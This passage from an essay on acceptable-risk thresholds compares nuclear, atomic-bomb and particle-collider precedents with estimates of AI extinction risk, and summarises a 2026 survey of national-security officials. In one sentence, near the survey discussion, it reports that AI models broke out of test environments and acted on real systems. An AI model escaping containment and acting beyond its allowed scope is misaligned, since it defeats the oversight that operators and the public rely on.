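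The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr suggested both an upper bound and a much lower design target for the risk from nuclear power, so that a designer who aimed at the target could be badly wrong about the risk and still stay under the bound. The upper bound was 100 per million per person a year, roughly the risk of routine living. The target was one in 100 million, the same figure that Stuart Russell later proposed for extinction. The panel's slow-progress estimate is below Starr's upper bound but about 1,800 times his target.

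Starr also thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* uses this argument against AI companies, which it accuses of setting their own risk tolerances and so deciding how much danger the public should accept. It is just as critical of arguments from "existential" risk, which it calls speculative, so it does not support the high estimates in the table.

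### Igniting the atmosphere and destroying the Earth

Physicists have twice considered what chance of killing everyone is small enough. During the Second World War, scientists on the US atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

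An event that kills everyone gives each child the same risk, so Compton's limit can be compared directly with the single total of 0.6 per million. Taken at face value, his limit is five times higher. Among the estimates in the table, only the superforecasters' 1 per million for extinction by 2030 would satisfy it. Compton was weighing the danger against the possibility of a Nazi bomb, so it would be odd to apply a looser limit to a commercial technology in peacetime.

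The story may not be true. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, thought Buck had misunderstood and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

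Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced three in a million. The project's technical report on ignition does not estimate its probability. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to risk humanity's future. If so, the figure is evidence of the risk one senior scientist found acceptable, though not of the actual danger.

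Kent's own limit is far stricter. It came out of the dispute over the Brookhaven particle collider, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the chance at less than 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and described this as a safe bound. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

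No laboratory would get permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The 120 is only an upper limit, since it comes from the physicists' bound on the risk, and the true risk could be far lower. Kent argues that the bound alone could not show that the collider was safe.

Kent draws on established policy on radiation hazards to conclude that the risk of such a catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a billionth of one per million. The limit is this low even if we assume a high tolerance for risk and place no value on future generations. Counting future lives could lower it by many orders of magnitude.

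Every estimate in the table far exceeds Kent's limit. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030, 0.12 per million a year, is about 120 million times that limit. The continuing-rate ceiling would also exceed the limit if it were the risk of a single catastrophe that killed everyone in the world. It would then amount to about 180,000 expected deaths a year.

A limit this low is hard to use. Kent concedes that it may be very difficult, "if not impossible", to find arguments that justify enough confidence. The chance of a mistake in any such argument is usually far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Applied to AI, the limit would in practice forbid any system if someone had described a credible way it could cause extinction. The limit also doesn't account for any benefit to the child.

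Kent's reasoning is more useful than the number because it shows that a per-child ceiling leaves out how many people are exposed. A tiny risk to each person adds up to a large expected toll across billions of people. Kent also wants people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on acceptable limits before it begins.

In the collider dispute, for example, the same group of physicists said that their bound made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one over those 50 million decades, so the bound was consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed in that time.

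### What national-security officials would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, named its survey project the AI Risk Barometer with Compton in mind. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

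Their limits varied widely:

- 35 per cent would accept less than a 1 per cent chance.
- 26 per cent would accept 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept at least 20 per cent.
- 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher.

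In the result that drew most attention, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit for what society should accept. That share covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. Respondents chose ranges, not exact numbers. Of the 56, 45 per cent chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, so they clearly think the danger exceeds what society should accept. Another 16 per cent chose the same range for both, so their exact figures could fall either way.

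The sample may also overrepresent people who are worried about AI. The think tank recruited respondents through professional networks and their recommendations, and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. On the other hand, the survey closed just before several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted on real systems. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure those incidents would have influenced the answers.

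The limits look stricter when converted into a risk for one child. A catastrophe that killed exactly ten million people would kill about 0.12 per cent of the world's population, so a 1 per cent chance of one before 2050 would give each child a risk of about 12 per million, or 0.5 per million a year. That is roughly a fortieth of the continuing-rate ceiling, and more than a third of respondents would not accept even that much.

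The child's risk would be higher if some of these disasters killed far more than 10 million people. But many respondents seem to have considered the size of the disaster as well as the risk to any one person. They were also adults weighing benefits to their country, not guardians deciding for a child.
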